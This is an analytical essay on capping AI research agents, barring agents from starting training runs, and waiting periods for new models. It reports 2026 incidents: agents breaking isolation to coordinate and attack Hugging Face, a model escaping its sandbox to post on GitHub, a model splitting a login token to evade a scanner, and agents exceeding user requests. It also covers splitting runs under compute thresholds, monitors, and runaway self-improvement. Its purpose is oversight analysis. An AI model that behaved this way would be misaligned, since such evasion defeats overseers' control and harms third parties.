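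The incident that Wijk and colleagues investigated shows how quickly agents can produce more activity than people can follow. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At one minute each, reading all the messages and files would take one person about seven months of full-time work.

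Wijk and colleagues had six days on site to investigate the incident and about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of tokens long. They say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that took a while to notice, including one agent that overlooked a large amount of data. The investigators also couldn't rule out that these agents had misled them, since the same model had taken part in the incident.

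A ceiling on a company's total number of agents would probably not have prevented this, since 1,200 agents would be only 4% of the 30,000 on Anthropic's platform. A limit on how many agents share one computing environment would have been more relevant, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Halving a group from 1,200 agents to 600 reduces the number of pairs from about 719,000 to about 180,000. Group size seems to have mattered in July, too. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gain information for the others, and together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone.

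Running fewer agents also lowers the chance that any of them does something rare. If one agent in 10,000 would break the rules by contacting other agents, and each acts independently, the chance that at least one does so is 95% among 30,000 agents and 26% among 3,000. But this behaviour wasn't very rare at OpenAI. The agents had set up another channel about five hours before the main one, and several people there told the investigators that these models had been improvising such channels since at least May. No practical limit on numbers will make a common behaviour unlikely, so a company has to fix the model or the barriers between agents.

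### When a few agents matter most

A limit on numbers also treats a brilliant agent and a mediocre one alike. The formula has a similar fault, because it implies that enough weak agents can always match a strong one. With *k* at 0.5, for example, a hundred agents do as much as one that is ten times as productive. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. More copies of an agent also don't help with the human-only tasks in his model.

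If he is right, a company could halve its number of agents and still move faster, because its next model could do something that no number of current agents can. The limit might encourage the company to adopt that model sooner, since each permitted agent would be more valuable. The test for resetting the limit would also fail, because no number of old agents can match one new agent on a task that the old ones always fail. A limit on numbers would then need a separate rule about which models may be used.

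The July incident gives the objection some support. One agent organised much of the joint work and gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, notes that this agent had the same task as the agent that started the main channel, but a larger budget. A limit on the number of copies would not have distinguished between the two, whereas a token limit for each agent would have restricted the larger budget directly. But nobody has shown that the larger budget made the agent so influential, and it still needed hundreds of others to carry out the work.

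Ten very capable agents may do more research than a thousand weak ones. This is a serious objection to limiting the number of agents as a way to slow research, and it gets stronger as models improve. The objection is weaker if the aim is to know what agents are doing, because ten agents leave only ten records, and a person can at least start reading them.

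## What does barring agents from starting training runs do?

A company can also bar agents from starting training runs without limiting how many agents it uses. Agents may still propose experiments, write the code and analyse the results, but only a person may start a job that changes a model's weights. Unlike a limit on numbers, the ban restricts a highly capable agent as much as a less capable one. Its effect on research depends on which jobs it covers.

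### What counts as a training run

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning all change a model's weights, so the ban covers all three. Pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months, while a fine-tuning job may take only minutes. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at each task to decide the reward. Researchers also do small trial runs of all three to test an idea before spending much on it.

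The maths idea could easily involve dozens of such jobs. An agent might fine-tune a small model to mark its own mistakes, then try 50 rewards in short reinforcement learning runs. The best reward might later be used to train a frontier model. Under a ban with no exceptions, a person would have to start every job.

Agents barred from starting training runs could still test a finished model with new prompts, generate data, study what happens inside the model or make its software run faster. But most capability research is about how to train models better, so a ban with no exceptions would be almost the same as requiring approval for every experiment, and reviewers would probably tire of it in the same way. The ban would also cover a lot of safety research. In Anthropic's trial on weak supervisors, the agents tested their ideas by training the stronger model, so people would have had to start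 each attempt.

### Ten decisions instead of 10,010

Most proposals for governing training therefore include a size threshold. Suppose a laboratory starts 10,000 small training runs and 10 large ones a month. If agents are barred from starting any of them, people must make 10,010 decisions. At 15 minutes each, these take about 2,500 hours, the full-time work of about 16 people. If the ban applies only to the large runs, people make 10 decisions and could spend 40 hours on each, for a total of 400 hours.

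The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have decimal places. The total is:

FLOP = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

Nvidia's H800 chip can do about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. A training run on 1,000 of these chips for 30 days at 25% of their top speed uses about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP and costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million on the same assumptions, though newer chips would probably do it for less.

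The company's scheduling software, which assigns chips to jobs, could enforce a threshold without relying on the agent's description of the run. 1,000 of these chips can do at most 8.5 × 10^22 operations in a day. If the threshold is higher than that, the software can let a job on 1,000 chips run for 24 hours and then stop it. But the software can't easily distinguish training a model from running one, so a cautious company would have to apply the threshold to every large job that an agent starts, including big tests of finished models.

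### Dividing a large run into small ones

A compute threshold that applies to each run separately is easy to get around. Training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a new run can start from one. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, an agent can do 10^26 FLOP of training in eleven consecutive runs, each slightly below the limit. An agent might do this without trying to evade the rule, since people also divide long training into stages.

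The company could instead add up all the compute that has gone into a model, as some laws already do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models as defined by California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, which set thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP for total training compute. This measure suits laws that need to define which models they cover, but it works badly for deciding which runs an agent may start. Any model fine-tuned from a frontier model has already passed the threshold, so a ten-minute job would need the same approval as a three-month one.

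A better definition would count only the compute added since a person last approved training on a model's weights, and would cover any training run that would take this total above a fixed allowance. With an allowance of 10^24 FLOP, an agent could do a thousand successive fine-tuning jobs of 10^21 FLOP each on a frontier model before it needed a person's approval, but it couldn't do a second pretraining run by splitting it into smaller jobs.

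The trigger could also be growth in compute. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises an early OpenAI policy that required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective training compute" doubled. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms, so a run that gets more from the same chips reaches the next test sooner. If effective compute grows from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, it doubles six times, however the company divides the work. Testing at each doubling would also give people a chance to stop a run partway through, which a rule about starting runs doesn't.

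None of these definitions covers an agent that trains many separate models. Such an agent could train 20 small specialist models and use their answers as training data for another model, keeping each run below the allowance. To prevent this, the company would need a monthly limit on the total compute used in training runs that agents start.

### How much research a threshold covers

Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, use a surprisingly small part of the compute that companies spend on research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used and compared it with total spending on research compute:

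| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research. A ban on only final runs would therefore still let agents start the work that uses roughly 77% to 90% of research compute. These estimates are rough. MiniMax's share for final runs falls to about 12% without its video models. OpenAI's figures are from 2024, and the split may have changed a lot since then, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending on all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion.

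A size threshold would probably cover somewhat more than these shares suggest. Epoch AI excludes "derisking runs", experiments that prepare for a final run, and some of these may be large enough to need approval. The shares also measure spending, not computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If experiments get half as many operations per dollar as final runs, the final runs that took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending would account for about 17.5% of its FLOP.

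A lower threshold covers more research but requires more decisions. Denain and Wu's figures don't show how compute divides between big and small experiments, so the middle row of this table is based on the assumption that 200 of the laboratory's 10,000 smaller runs are medium-sized and use 30% of its research compute. Two other assumptions in the table are that the ten largest runs use 10% and that work without training uses another 10%.

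| Runs that people must start | Decisions a month | Share of research compute covered |
|---|---|---|
| The ten largest | 10 | 10% |
| Large and medium-sized | 210 | 40% |
| All | 10,010 | 90% |

The middle option looks feasible because 210 decisions at two hours each take 420 hours, about as long as reviewing the ten largest runs for 40 hours each.

The size of a training run is also an imperfect guide to how capable the model will be. GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A threshold set at the compute used for GPT-4.5 would have missed GPT-5.

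OpenAI has proposed thresholds based on capability instead. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two weaknesses. Laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values, and perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The first hardly matters for a cap inside one company, but the second matters more because many of the missed gains come from reinforcement learning, which the ban is supposed to cover.

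Whether barring agents from starting large training runs slows research depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that work only at larger scales. If so, refusing large runs would slow the search for new ideas as well as the next model. He counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as evidence against that possibility. The ban causes no delay if people approve the large runs while earlier ones still occupy the chips.

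### Pressing the button or making the decision

Suppose an agent has chosen the data and settings for a large run with the new maths reward and reserved the chips. It messages a researcher, who clicks "start". The company has complied with the ban, but the agent has made every decision that matters. To decide for herself, the researcher needs evidence that could lead her to refuse, and enough time to read it.

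A company could require a safety case, which other industries use, before a large training run starts. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, including training and fine-tuning.

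OpenAI described what this might involve in a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For the maths run, staff would first check whether the model could earn the reward by cheating, perhaps by making mistakes on purpose and then correcting them. They would review the training data by hand and with agents, and adjust the grader to penalise such tricks. They would also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that would block the run.

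The next part of the case is containment. Staff would use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandbox, the closed environment where the model trains, and fix any gaps they find. During the run, a live monitor would look for harmful actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically if necessary. The company would store the agents' records where nobody can edit them.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi also outlines an approval process. Staff would write down their objections beforehand, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the run. The company would also need to list the remaining risks and be able to pause the run or return to an earlier version. If each of the three leaders spends four hours on a run, ten runs a month would take 120 hours of their combined time. At 10,010 runs a month, the total would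 be about 120,000 hours, so this kind of safety case is practical only with a threshold.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. thezvi doubts that even the full list would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Those reviews are useful, but they happen after training, so they can't replace a decision about whether to start it.

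The people who decide whether to start a training run may also want it to go ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, leadership can reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. thezvi would like the board and technical staff to be able to block training too.

A ban also needs a rule for restarts, because large runs often crash. If 10,000 chips sit idle for eight hours while the only authorised person sleeps, the company loses $160,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The company could safely let agents restart a run from its last checkpoint with the same settings. But an agent that changes the data or the reward while repairing a run should need new approval, because it is starting a different run from the one people approved.

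### Would the ban change anything now?

If the threshold is high, the ban would probably change very little in 2026, because people already decide whether to start most large runs. This fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. OpenAI wrote in September that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

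Agents also still lack some of the judgement needed to decide on a large run. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. An agent that can't design a useful evaluation probably can't be relied on to write a good safety case either.

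A ban on agents starting any training run would have a large effect immediately, since agents already run many small experiments with little help. If the ban applied only above a threshold, it could disrupt research very little or a great deal, depending on where the threshold was set.

The case for a high threshold rests mostly on what agents may do later. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would "play a larger role soon", The Indian Express reported. A company can set up permissions, safety cases and named approvers more easily while people still decide whether to start large training runs than after agents have taken over. But the threshold would need regular revision. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 2.5-fold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and an agent might then be able to train it without reaching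 the threshold.

Even with the right threshold, people could lose control of the decision to start a large run. If agents choose the methods for that run based on thousands of small runs they started themselves, the person who approves it depends almost entirely on the agents' evidence. Before approving it, staff could rerun a few of the small runs, chosen at random, and check that the results match.

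## What would a waiting period for new models do?

A waiting period would stop a company from putting its newest model to work on the next one the day training ends, which all of the limits above would allow. Amodei (2026) proposed a legal waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as part of a framework for companies at or near the frontier that he published on 30 November. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

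Amodei does not object to much of what AI already does inside AI companies, such as writing code that filters training data, but he thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without people. He wants "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes", as the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes him in a critical reply, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström thinks Amodei's line is far too lax. A waiting period draws the line mostly by date, so nobody has to judge whether a person or an AI led each task.

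Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it immediately. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Amodei presented this wait and his other voluntary steps, including a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next pretraining run, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

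### Working one model behind

During a waiting period, the company's agents keep running on the previous model. How much the company loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is and how often new models arrive.

METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of how often new models finish training. According to The Indian Express, the study dated three unreleased models. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Six weeks between models is a reasonable estimate, but because only the months are given, the average gap could be anywhere from about two weeks to two months. A 60-day wait would have kept Model 2 out of capability research until around September, when Model 3 had finished training or nearly had.

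Suppose each model makes research 15% faster than the last, and a new one arrives every 42 days. Under a 14-day wait, the laboratory uses the older model for the first 14 days of every 42. Research on those days is about 13% slower than it could have been (1/1.15 is about 0.87). Those days are a third of the total, so research is about 4% slower on average.

A 60-day wait is longer than the 42 days between models, so the laboratory is always at least one model behind. In each 42-day cycle, it is one model behind for 24 days and two behind for 18 days, during which it works 24% more slowly. On average, it works about 18% more slowly. With a 90-day wait, it is two models behind most of the time and occasionally three, and it works about 26% more slowly on average.

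A formula gives nearly the same answers:

loss ≈ 1 − g^(−w/T)

Here *g* is how many times faster each model makes research, *w* is the wait in days, and *T* is the number of days between models. If models arrive faster, the same wait costs more:

| A new model every | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 days | 2% | 9% | 14% |
| 42 days | 4% | 18% | 26% |
| 21 days | 9% | 33% | 45% |

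The table assumes that each model still adds 15% when models arrive sooner. If the laboratory only divides the same progress into smaller steps, with a 7% gain every 21 days, a 14-day wait slows research by about 4.5%, almost the same as before. The effect of the wait therefore depends on how quickly research is speeding up, regardless of how many models that takes. A fixed limit on the number of agents restricts research less as models improve, but a fixed wait slows it more if the improvement accelerates.

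The 15% is an assumption, and METR's results suggest it is high. If Anthropic's pace doubled over the year to October 2026, and a new model arrived every 42 days throughout, each model would have added about 8% to the pace. The three waits would then slow research by about 2.5%, 10% and 15%. The slowdowns would be smaller still if something other than AI caused part of the doubling. But if the pace climbed steadily and averaged METR's figure of 1.9 times its old level over the year, it must have ended at more than 3 times that level, and each model would have added about 14%.

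Researchers could also reduce the loss by planning around the wait. If they know a better model will be available in ten days, they can put off the hardest debugging and do work that the old model does well. And if the lab is short of chips, faster agents may have little to do in the first two weeks anyway.

### How long a delay?

Slower research also delays the next model, which the example leaves out by fixing the gap at 42 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delay to two milestones. One is an AI system that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work. The other is a system that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

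| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A two-month delay is at least consistent with the worked example, since a laboratory with ten months of research left would need a little over twelve if it lost 18% of its speed. The second milestone is delayed more, probably because by then AI does more of the research and each new model matters more.

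Lifland calls the effect of a 14-day wait "non-negligible" and recommends a wait longer than 90 days. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so even five months would be a small part of what he wants.

Häggström, who would rather Anthropic stopped altogether, estimated the most time that the 14-day trial could gain. He assumed that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI from taking control after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, or less than three months. He considers this estimate generous because six generations may be far too many and because he assumed no progress during the waits.

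In fact the older model keeps working, so the gain is smaller than 84 days. While a wait is shorter than the gap between models, each one costs *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days of progress:

| Each new model makes research | Days lost per model, with a 14-day wait | Days lost over six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times as fast | 1.8 | 11 |
| 2 times as fast | 7 | 42 |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 | 76 |
| Unlimited | 14 | 84 |

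At 15% per model, Anthropic's trial would gain about eleven days. The gain approaches Häggström's figure only if each model is so much better than the last that the older model's work hardly counts. By his method, the legal wait would gain 360 to 540 days over six generations, which is an upper limit for the same reason.

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to as well. In the worked example, a laboratory that waits 60 days loses 18% of its speed and falls about two months behind an equally fast rival in a year, while one that waits 14 days loses 4% and falls about two weeks behind. Parekh notes that Amodei wrote that the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 60 days alone could therefore lose most of a lead, but it could probably wait 14 days without losing much of it.

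### The tightest loop

Amodei partly answered the complaint about length in advance. The Straits Times reported that he called the trial a small first step and argued that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. On this view, having a delay matters more than how long it lasts.

A waiting period matters if research becomes very fast. Suppose a future model can complete a round of improvement in two days, and each round doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the next round would take one day, the one after half a day, and so on. Ignoring every other limit, the series would finish within four days, before anybody had properly tested even the first new model. With a wait, people would have at least 14 days to notice what was happening and stop it.

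But the older model can keep working during the wait. In the 14 days after it produces its first successor, it could complete seven more rounds at two days each. The successors' waits would then end one after another, two days apart, and research would start doubling in speed again. So a 14-day wait would delay this runaway loop by about two weeks and make it less abrupt, but wouldn't prevent it.

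A stricter version would bar the company from starting to build the next model until the previous one's waiting period had ended. That would allow at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90, though each generation could still be a large step. It would halt a lot of ordinary development, since companies now prepare several models at the same time.

Nobody has a loop this fast yet. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, who take longer than two days per generation. Some observers expect this to change soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quoted Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's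 research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both forecasts extend short trends, so they could easily be wrong.

If they are roughly right, the trial is useful in 2026 mainly as practice. Anthropic can find out which teams ask for exceptions, which tools switch to the newest model automatically, and how much work people postpone. Lifland also counts practice as a benefit. A company that has never kept a new model from its researchers would probably struggle to start when that model could do a month of their work in a day.

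### Which models have to wait?

Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could lengthen the wait, but someone also has to decide which models are "significantly more capable" and so have to wait. Another of his principles would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set those thresholds, and Amodei gave no values for them, according to Diario TI. The same agency could define "significantly more capable", and its definition could matter as much as the length of the wait.

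Suppose the agency calls an improvement significant if a new model makes research at least 20% faster than the previous model did. A laboratory whose models each add 15% would never have to wait. With a new model every 42 days, its research would still speed up more than threefold in a year. The agency could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. Two gains of 15% compound to 32%, so the second model would have to wait.

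That still lets the first model through. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that every small improvement has to wait, which he calls generous. A law that exempted some small improvements would delay progress less than he projects. Anthropic's trial is broader than the proposed law in this respect because it applies to every model that advances the frontier by any amount, though Anthropic decides which models meet that test.

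The agency would also need a way to measure how much better a new model is at AI research. A wait would achieve little if a model were far better than its predecessor at biology but no better at AI research. Parekh writes that Amodei credited OpenAI for proposing perplexity as the measure. But perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, which research agents depend on. An outside evaluator could instead compare the old and new models on the same research tasks, as it could for a limit on the number of agents.

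The rule also has to define when the wait starts. In Anthropic's trial, the 14 days begin when training ends. A company could end training early, let the wait run out, and meanwhile train a copy of the model further. If the copy counted as the same model, it could start on capability research as soon as it was ready. A half-trained model may also be more useful than the previous finished one, and a rule about the days after training doesn't clearly cover research that uses the new model before training ends. Anthropic may well intend to rule out both practices, but a law would have to do so explicitly.

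### Who keeps count of the days?

Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety work. That discretion matters more under this cap than under the others because the exemption lets some staff use the new model from the first day. Code that a safety team writes with the new model could easily end up in the next training run. The trial would be stricter if Anthropic counted such mixed work as capability work, as it does when it measures compute.

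Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic would know whether the company had waited. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge where capability work begins, but he didn't say that anyone would verify the 14-day wait, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. The post compares the trial to the written rules its author gives the coding agents he runs every day. One of those agents twice pushed code to a shared repository despite a rule in capital letters forbidding it.

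Software could enforce the wait better than a written rule. It could refuse any request to the new model that didn't come from a project the company had registered as safety or security work. Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, according to Parekh, so it may have much of what it needs to do this. An evaluator could then pick registered projects at random and ask what they were for.

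The evaluators would need access to those records. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully delivered it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A log of which projects used a model, and when, would reveal less than the research itself, so it is a fairly modest request.

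A 14-day wait might change nothing, even if the company follows it exactly, if testing already takes that long. Companies test a new model before they let all of their staff use it, and The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. If testing takes 14 days or more and no capability researcher can use the model in the meantime, the wait adds no delay. If testing takes ten days, the wait adds four days. In the worked example, ten days of testing would already reduce research speed by about 3%, and the 14-day wait would increase that reduction to a little over 4%.

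A 60-day legal wait would be much harder to absorb, raising the loss from 3% to 18%. Some of that time would go to a risk assessment, which another of Amodei's principles would have the law require whenever a company starts using a new frontier model internally. The company would have less reason to rush the assessment, because finishing early wouldn't get the model into capability research any sooner.

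Anthropic could show how much delay its own trial adds by publishing the date each new model finished training, the date it passed its tests for internal use, and the date capability researchers first used it.

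## What happened when AI companies restricted their own agents?

Anthropic's 14-day wait is too new to have produced results. But OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own models several times in 2026, often after a model did something nobody had authorised. Most of these restrictions stopped some kind of training or held back a product, but they weren't caps on research agents, which could carry on with other research.

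| Company | What it restricted | How long | Kind of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal use of a long-running model | Not disclosed; over some weeks before 20 July | Cap on agents |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks in summer | Pause in training |
| OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Pause in training |
| OpenAI | Tool-using work with its most capable models | From September; no end date given | Cap on agents and pause in training |
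| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, longer for some | Pause in training |
| Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | Not disclosed | Cap on agents |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Pause in training |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Still in force on 30 November | Delay in release |

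A halt to tool-using work counts as a cap on agents because an agent that can't run code can't do experiments.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. It began to get around its restrictions while OpenAI was allowing only limited, monitored internal use.

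In one test, the model found a significant improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

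On another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed. A person approving each action separately might have allowed every step.

OpenAI stopped using the model internally. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. That rating seems a little lenient, since they missed a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill,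 which did no damage only because it timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July the model had been back for several weeks without seriously evading the safeguards. The company didn't disclose how long the suspension had lasted.

This is the clearest example of a cap among the 2026 cases. It ended when the model passed its tests instead of on a fixed date. OpenAI probably lost some research because of it, since the model could clearly do useful work. Other contestants copied the model's speedrun method, and a series of record-setting entries citing it cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. OpenAI gave no estimate of the loss.

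### The summer pauses

On 20 July, the day it published that account, OpenAI shut down the service its training jobs used to run code, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in the incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume.

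OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in the meantime. OpenAI used this work partly to check its safeguards and gather evidence about how its models behaved.

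The large run restarted on 28 August, once OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Because the runs did not restart simply in order from small to large, a size threshold would have described this pause badly.

The new requirements included stronger sandboxes, tighter control of internet access and much wider monitoring. OpenAI had previously mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and large reinforcement learning runs, which left some other work involving tools unmonitored. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can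 establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore run about 17% fewer agents (1/1.2 is about 0.83). If doubling research output takes four times as many agents, as in the earlier example, output would fall by about 9%, or four to five weeks of progress a year. On these assumptions, monitoring would eventually set research back more than the two-week pause. A company that can buy more chips could avoid the slowdown by spending more money.

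### Where the computing power went

The only published measurement of how any of these restrictions affected research comes from August. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. After that, Astra could run only in higher-security research environments, and many of its jobs had to wait until staff moved them there.

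In the following week, OpenAI reported in September, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

Researchers mostly found other uses for the chips. OpenAI's staff told the company the same. One would expect this if a shortage of chips were limiting research, because a company with idle chips and a queue of experiments will run whichever experiments the rules still allow.

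How much research OpenAI lost depends on how valuable the substitute work was. The same figures give a loss of about 2% if an hour of computing on another model was worth as much as an hour on Astra, and about 14% if it was worth half as much. OpenAI published nothing that would show which estimate is closer.

This week may also not have been typical. OpenAI's training had already fallen sharply after 20 July, so the comparison starts from a low level. Most of the computing power that Astra used between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. The August restriction may therefore have displaced a lot of safety testing, at least until OpenAI moved those jobs to the new environments, ahead of other jobs.

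The July shutdown seems to have been harder to work around. OpenAI says computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and reports no comparable shift to other models. That makes sense because the July restriction removed a service that many kinds of training used, whereas the August one applied to one class of model. A cap on a company's best research agents would probably work more like the August restriction, with much of the work moving to the next-best model. To prevent this, the cap would also have to cover either the older models or the chips.

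### OpenAI's September halt

In September, OpenAI went further and halted training, evaluation and other tool-using work with its most capable models. Reports point to two possible triggers, and both could have contributed. Business Day reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond what users asked while searching federal government websites. Business Standard linked the halt to an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

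This halt came closest to a full pause, at least for OpenAI's best models. But a less capable model could presumably still write code and run experiments, so the company's research agents may have kept working at a lower level.

OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again as AI developed. It set no date and no public test for resuming. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company had paused "at a real competitive cost". Their past tense suggests that at least some of the work had resumed, but they didn't say when, or whether all of it had.

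They also gave no figure for the cost of the pause. It may well have been large, but they had a reason to emphasise it. Their essay argues for shared safety standards so that careful companies don't fall behind, and a costly pause supports that argument.

### Anthropic's August pause

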